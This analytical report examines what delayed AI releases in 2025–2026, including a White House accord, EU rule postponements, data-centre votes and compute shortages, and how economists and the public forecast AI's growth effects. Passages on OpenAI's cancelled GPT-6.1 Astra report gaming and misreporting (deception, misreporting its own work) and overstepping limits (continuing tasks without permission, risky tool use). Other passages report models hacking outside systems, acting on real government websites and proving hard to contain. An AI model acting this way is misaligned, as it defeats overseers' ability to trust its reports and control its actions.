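At the federal level, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. It creates no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation, although it leaves room for later laws.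 Neither SB 53 nor the accord requires developers to get a model approved before release.

On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use them through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

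A government can also slow a release without a law. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026, because of security concerns, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with access approved customer by customer. A company that wants government contracts and friendly regulators has good reason to agree.

The delays since 2025 have had several causes, and only one of these examples comes with dates that allow even a rough estimate of its length:

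| Cause | Example | What it held back | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | EU rules for high-risk AI | Perhaps some purchases by cautious firms | Unknown |
| Government request | GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Access for all customers at once | Unknown |
| Company policy | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An upgrade to OpenAI's best model | Two to seven weeks |
| Local opposition | Ballot measures, November 2026 | Future data centres | Unknown |
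| Shortage of computing | ChatGPT Pro, September 2026 | New subscriptions | Temporary |

### Europe's postponed rules

The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because technical standards were late. A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies with the law, so without them it has to work out for itself what the law requires. The European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

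The postponement could either speed up or delay a bank's purchase of software that scores loan applicants. The bank can use the software for 16 more months before the high-risk rules apply, and banks welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). But a bank that was waiting to learn exactly what the rules would require must now wait longer. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and have only given the EU more time. If so, the same uncertainty could return in 2027.

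The new deadline could speed up some launches. As passed in 2024, the Act covers most high-risk systems launched before the deadline only if their design later changes significantly. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major changes afterwards, which would bring adoption forward but discourage improvements.

There is no good evidence yet that the Act delayed any particular system. Until a few months before August 2026, firms expected the high-risk rules to apply that month, so some may have put off purchases in 2025 and early 2026. Researchers could check by comparing sales of high-risk systems with sales of similar AI tools that the rules don't cover, in Europe and elsewhere. Other duties took effect on schedule. Since August, for example, banks have had to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, which probably costs too little to delay many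 purchases.

### OpenAI's cancelled upgrade

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as an upgrade to GPT-6 Astra, launched in early September. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT‑6.1 Astra had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this was risky.

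These faults matter more in an agent than in a chatbot. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the new model to improve mainly at handling tasks without human help. A firm can't safely leave an agent alone if it misreports its own work, so the faults would have reduced the upgrade's benefit.

Customers kept GPT-6 Astra until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the new model second among all models on 17 November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), and it had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. Customers waited roughly two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out.

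That is how long customers waited for an upgrade, but OpenAI's progress may have been delayed by a different amount. If GPT-6.2 would have arrived in mid-November anyway, customers lost only a few weeks' use of a less reliable model. If OpenAI moved researchers off GPT-6.2 to study what went wrong with GPT-6.1, then GPT-6.2 was late too, though what they learned may have made it better. Only someone with access to OpenAI's internal schedules could tell.

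OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's policy required stronger safeguards for such a model, but it was on sale by 11 September. Work on the safeguards had begun before the announcement, so the gap of ten days or less understates the time spent meeting the policy. Astra's cyber abilities changed the terms of its release but didn't prevent it, whereas poor alignment stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1.

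In November, OpenAI went further and said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases in general. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes alignment tests before staff can use a new model internally, and further safeguards before customers can. The claim that releases have slowed is plausible because each extra test takes time, but OpenAI's statement doesn't show how long the delays are. OpenAI also benefits from appearing careful. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

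### Pauses in training and models that stay inside companies

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was slowing the development of new models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the attack involving Hugging Face described earlier and to early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) says the pause covered only some training.

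GPT-6 Astra still came out within about three weeks, because a pause in training doesn't delay a model that is nearly finished. The effect of a pause appears months later, when the next model is later or weaker than it would have been, and by then it is hard to separate from other causes. For example, the August pause might have delayed GPT-6.2, but so might the problems with GPT-6.1.

OpenAI referred to the pause again on 30 November, in a statement that called for limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the company said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and had lost ground to competitors as a result. OpenAI wants all developers to follow the same rules, which would reduce that disadvantage. Gan's model of competing companies supports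 a common rule for the same reason. OpenAI's claim that it lost ground is hard to check without knowing how long the pause lasted.

Future checks may come before a model is ready for release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Amodei's proposed law would limit the pace of development as well as release. A check during training could prevent accidents inside the company that a release test would come too late to stop. But it could also delay every later step, including safety research on the finished model.

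In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations after its models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It announced the suspension in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 a month later, on 9 November, so the suspension did not cause a long delay. But it may have weakened the evaluations, because a test without the real internet is a poorer guide to how an agent will behave when it has access.

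The largest delay may be to models the public hasn't seen. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought this was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

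The report is good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but weak evidence of how long customers are waiting. AI companies always have unreleased models, because testing and preparation take time. The wait is a new delay only if it is longer than it was in, say, 2024.

A company that withholds a model from customers can also keep using it internally. Axios reports that staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An internal model could write code and speed up AI research, so capabilities might keep advancing while the rest of the economy worked with older models. The first gains would then go to AI companies, and a later release could bring several generations of progress at once. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

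### Votes against data centres and shortages of power and chips

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres in nearly all, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), on Political Wire. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents were worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Few of these concerns are about whether AI behaves as intended, so better alignment would probably not have changed the result.

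The number of local votes against data centres doesn't measure how much computing capacity the country lost, because a ban in a town where nobody planned to build counts as much as a vote that stopped a huge project. A developer may also move to the next county (leakage), in which case the AI industry loses only the extra time and money spent on a new site.

How long a local construction ban delays a project depends on the power supply. Suppose a developer has to wait three years to connect a site to the grid, and the town bans construction for one year. The ban adds no delay if the developer keeps its place in the queue. But if the developer has to move and join another queue, a ban passed in the second year could delay the project by two years.

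Such waits are common. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), by Asianet Newsable, reports that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting data centre growth. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, double what they use now. In Texas and Northern Virginia, planned projects far exceed what the grid can supply, so developers will not build all of them. Some of the data centres that voters rejected might never have opened anyway.

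Researchers would normally try to separate the two causes by comparing towns where a ban narrowly passed with towns where it narrowly failed, but almost no bans failed in the November votes. A better comparison would match each town that voted for restrictions with a similar town that had no vote but had a proposed data centre of about the same size and the same expected wait for power.

Computing shortages also make it harder to tell whether a company has delayed access to its AI for safety reasons. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, because GPT-6 Astra was using so much computing capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

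The computing shortage may also have given OpenAI a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1. A company that can't serve all its existing customers loses less by delaying a product that would attract more. Safety is more likely to have been the main reason, because Jain described specific failures in alignment tests. But OpenAI might be less willing to delay a release once it has spare computing capacity.

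### Whether customers moved to Chinese models

Critics of American AI rules often warn that customers will switch to Chinese models. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were already adopting Chinese open-weight models. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

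According to the report, Chinese models attract customers because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work. These qualities would attract customers even if the United States had no AI rules, so the report isn't evidence of leakage caused by rules. American prices may include some of the cost of safety work, so company policy could have a small indirect effect, but the low price of Chinese models alone doesn't show that it does.

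OpenAI's cancelled upgrade probably led few customers to switch to Chinese models either. The AI Futures Project estimates America's lead over China at four to eight months, while OpenAI's customers waited two to seven weeks. Anyone who needed the most capable model could do better by staying with GPT-6 Astra or moving to another American company. Chinese models are a closer substitute for routine work, where a firm can pay less for last year's abilities.

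That could change if delays grew longer than the American lead. The companies in the House report have already learned to run Chinese models, so they could easily move more of their work to those models. To detect this kind of leakage, a researcher would need to know when each firm switched, for which tasks, and whether a rule had just made an American model late, weaker or more expensive. A rise in Chinese model use among OpenAI's customers in October, with no similar rise among Google's, would be much better evidence than a list of companies.

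The House report's recommendations could also cause delays. It recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warns that removing them later would take years. Firms affected by such a ban would have to pay for American models, build on American open-weight ones or use less AI. China's draft export controls could also reduce the supply of Chinese models, although open-source exports would get simplified licences under the draft.

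### Why national output doesn't show the effect

No delay since 2025 has yet had a measured effect on national output, and a rough calculation suggests that such effects would be too small to detect. Korinek and colleagues estimated that about 1.4 percent of human work in the United States involved AI in mid-2026. If AI makes that work 35 percent more productive, it contributes about 0.25 percent of output by their formula. If a cancelled upgrade would have increased that contribution by a tenth for all US users, and its replacement arrived six weeks late, the loss would be about 0.003 percent of a year's output, or roughly $1 billion, which is far smaller than ordinary errors in the national accounts.

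Even this figure is too high for one company's model, because it assumes that every user would have benefited. But delays that affect the whole industry and accumulate over several years could cost much more. In the scenarios described earlier, a one-year delay to AI's whole path would lower American GDP in 2030 by between 0.4 and 12.5 percent.

Measuring these delays and their effects would take data that companies mostly keep private. For each model, researchers would need the date when training finished, the planned and actual release dates, and the reason for any difference. They would also need to know how much work customers moved to the new model and how much more those customers produced with it. They could then compare firms that depended on the delayed model with similar firms that used another company's. For data centres, they would need to know the size of each rejected project,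 its expected connection date, and whether the developer built it somewhere else.

Public statistics are a poor way to measure the missing model's effect, because any dip in business use of AI in the autumn of 2026 could also have come from the Census Bureau's new survey wording.

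## What firms, economists and forecasters expect

Statistical offices ask firms why they don't use AI. The answers could help show whether rules are holding adoption back, but they depend heavily on which firms the offices ask.

### Why firms say they don't use AI

The US Census Bureau asked businesses in the winter of 2023–24 why they didn't use AI, and the most common reason was that it didn't apply to their business. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks a similar question, but only of firms that have considered AI and don't use it. Its list of possible reasons includes cost, lack of expertise, worries about data protection, and unclear legal consequences, such as who is liable if AI causes damage. Firms that have never considered AI are unlikely to have worried about liability, so Eurostat's question probably makes legal obstacles look more common than they would if all non-users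 were asked. Neither question covers firms that use AI but avoid it for some tasks because of a rule.

Firms that say AI doesn't apply to them may mean different things. A roofing company may mean that a chatbot can't repair a roof. An accountant may mean that current products aren't good enough, and could answer differently when a better product comes out. Licensing and liability rules aren't holding back either firm today, but a limit on developing stronger models might delay the accountant's use of AI.

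Firms that use AI can also report how often it makes mistakes and how long checking takes, while other firms have to guess. Some managers may not know whether their staff use AI. Korinek and colleagues cite Census data from late 2025 in which 18 percent of firms used AI, but 23 percent had workers who used generative AI in their tasks. So in at least 5 percent of firms, staff used AI although the firm wasn't counted as a user.

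Even an accurate list of obstacles doesn't show what would happen if a government removed one of them. Suppose 100 firms have put off using AI and 50 of them blame unclear law, but 40 of those 50 also lack trained staff. Clearer law would let only 10 of them start at once. But it might also help firms that never mentioned the law, by encouraging suppliers to make products that suit them. To measure the effect, researchers would need a difference-in-differences study like those done on GDPR.

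### Growth forecasts from economists and AI experts

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave the chance that AI would come closest to each of three levels by the end of 2030:

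| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | 47% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people | 14% |

In the scenarios, AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. Alignment progress is therefore partly built in, because an agent that often cheats isn't reliable, however capable it is.

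The respondents then forecast annual GDP growth, first given everything they expected and then on the assumption that AI progress was rapid. These are the median answers:

| | Growth 2025–29 | 2025–29 if progress is rapid | Growth 2045–49 | 2045–49 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
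| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even the ordinary forecasts are slightly more optimistic than those of government agencies and private forecasters, who typically expect growth of about 2 percent in the medium run, but they are far from an economic transformation. If AI progress is rapid, economists expect work to change more than growth. They expect that the share of adults in the labour force would fall from about 62 to 55 percent by 2050, and that AI would account for roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs.

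Economists gave several reasons for expecting so little extra growth from much better AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, lists the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, tasks where people remain the bottleneck, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The first two are the historical lags and weak links described earlier. Some economists also thought very rapid progress could reduce growth, for example through unrest, war or many people leaving work.

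James Pethokoukis (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives a starker account in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*. He reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute survey that spring, roughly four in five people in each group expected the world of late 2030 to resemble that of 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the 61 percent chance that the average economist gave to moderate or rapid progress, unless a world that resembles 2026 can include the moderate scenario. Economists, superforecasters and the public gave the slow and moderate scenarios a combined probability of 82 to 87 percent, but these are average probabilities, which don't show what share of people expected those scenarios.

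Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts of long-run growth differed mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. If that is right, learning exactly how long a rule delays the next model would settle only a small part of the argument about the rule's economic cost.

The survey's sample is a weakness. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger, less often cited and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and location changed the results little, but it can't correct for whatever traits made some experts willing to complete such a long survey.

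The forecasts are also getting old. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked a separate panel how important AI would be by 2040. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 53 percent of experts thought AI would most likely rank as a "technology of the century", like electricity, up from 38 percent nine months earlier. The experts also predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. A preview of Claude Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Economists might well forecast higher growth today than they did last winter.

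### Whether the forecasts depended on regulation or safety

Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation could delay the use of capable systems, so the growth forecasts include some allowance for it. Nobody can tell how much, because the researchers didn't ask for separate forecasts with and without a safety rule.

They did ask about six other policies: retraining, better unemployment insurance, a universal basic income, a job guarantee, a tax on compute, and a "Manhattan Project" that would spend about $120 billion a year on speeding up AI. The compute tax comes closest to a control on AI, and 46 percent of economists opposed it. Economists expected the Manhattan Project to add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, the same as retraining. They apparently don't think developing better models is what limits growth this decade. Slowing development could still have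 a larger effect on growth than speeding it up, because extra money could achieve little in an industry that already spends heavily, while a strict limit could hold it back.

In the rapid scenario, growth of 3.3 percent instead of 2.5 percent for five years would leave GDP about 4 percent higher. That difference doesn't isolate the effect of a rule that would prevent rapid progress, because the ordinary forecast already includes some chance of such progress. A world in which AI advances rapidly probably also differs in other ways, such as having more investment or looser rules.

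Many experts expect governments to intervene. In May and June 2026, the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated when the United States, Britain or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance of this by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. Those who expected it later argued that companies' voluntary restraint replaces government action. The record since 2025 fits that argument fairly well.

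Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as a restriction under the survey question because the models had already been released. A forecast of "restrictions on release" can therefore miss rules that greatly affect customers.

The panel's median estimate of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Panellists explained that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They put the risk of such a catastrophe from all causes at 15 percent with rapid progress, and their answers imply roughly 7 percent with slow progress. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, by contrast, faster growth can lower the total risk. The experts may not share the model's assumption that protective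 technologies speed up along with dangerous ones. Neither the survey nor the model estimates how much a particular rule would lower the risk.

### What the American public expects

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, how much people would use it for the tasks it could do, how much time it would save, and whether it would work alone. They also asked how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

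Almost a quarter of respondents thought AI could already build and maintain a software product. About half (52 percent) expected it to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030. On a Nobel-level scientific discovery, 39 percent expected AI to make one by 2030 and 40 percent thought it never would.

The median respondent expected AI to be able to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of the work it could do. The median respondent also expected AI to cut the time for a suitable task by about a third and to work alone about half the time. A displaced worker would need about eight months to find a new job, compared with about three months for a normal job search. Answers varied widely. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on suitable tasks, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time by at least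 half.

Korinek and colleagues then ran their growth model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030 than without AI, with unemployment at 4.6 percent. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranged from 3 to 19 percent.

The GDP forecast comes from the model rather than from the respondents themselves, and it is higher than the one the public gave Karger and colleagues directly. A gain of 8.6 percent by 2030 implies growth of about 3.7 percent a year over 2025–29, compared with the public's forecast of 2.4 percent. The later survey came after several months of rapid progress in AI, which may explain some of the gap. Most people also have little practice at turning a view about tasks into a growth rate. But those who forecast growth directly may have allowed for things the model leaves out, such as a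 recession or a political backlash against AI.

The answer about how much AI will be used comes closest to a view on regulation. People who expect AI to do 40 percent of the work it could do may be thinking of the law, distrust, cost or habit. The question doesn't separate these reasons, so researchers would have to ask directly how much of the shortfall people attribute to regulation.

A follow-up, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), compared the public with people who build AI. It found that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half expected it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers. The staff see new models first, but they work in a field where AI is unusually useful and at a company that gains from high expectations.

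Among both the public and the staff, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. The two groups therefore seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how it would affect jobs. Karger and colleagues found nearly the reverse among experts forecasting the long run, so the main source of disagreement probably depends on whom researchers ask and what they ask about.

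### Where the forecasts fall below the growth models

AI in the rapid scenario is at least as capable as in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, yet economists expect much less growth from it. They forecast 3.3 percent a year in the rapid scenario, while the model by Korinek and colleagues projects average growth over 2025–29 of nearly 8 percent a year in the extreme scenario and about 3.7 percent in the substantial one.

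Timing explains part of this, since AI might reach the rapid level only at the end of 2030, after the five-year period. But timing can't explain why economists still expect only 3.5 percent growth in 2045–49, when growth in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation approaches 10 percent by 2040. Their slower simulation, in which growth is still only 2.5 percent in 2075, is closer to the median economist's forecast that doesn't assume rapid progress.

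The economists could be right if adoption is very slow or a few human tasks limit everything else. They could also be relying too heavily on the past, in which no rich country sustained growth of 10 percent. Their forecasts are also very uncertain. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave an 80 percent chance that growth in 2045–49 would be between 1 and 7 percent. The superforecasters' similar medians only mildly support the economists' forecasts, because most superforecasters earned the title by predicting geopolitical events, and nobody has a record of predicting what happens after machines outperform people at most work.

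If the economists are right, holding back the strongest models for a year would reduce output relatively little, and obstacles to adoption would deserve more attention.

### The July 2026 letter

More than 200 economists and technology figures published an open letter about AI on 13 July 2026. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI*, reports that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. More than half of the other signatories were economists, and more than a dozen were Nobel laureates. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the investor Vinod Khosla and Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean also signed. So did nearly two dozen employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, including the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

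They asked policymakers to take advice from economists and technologists and build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards benefiting humanity. They warned that AI might bring a larger change than the Industrial Revolution in far less time, with both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards.

The letter can be consistent with a median growth forecast of 2.5 percent, different as they sound, because the signatories wrote about what AI "may" do over ten years. Someone who gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance can forecast ordinary growth and still want governments to prepare. The signatories also chose to sign, so their number doesn't show what most economists think. Brynjolfsson and Korinek had each worked on research described earlier into AI's economic effects, so the letter isn't fully independent support for that research.

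The wording is broad enough that a supporter of compulsory testing could sign it, and so could someone who wants tax incentives for AI that helps workers and no limits on development. The statement is good evidence that many prominent economists take a fast transition seriously, but it gives no estimate of how much any guardrail would slow one.
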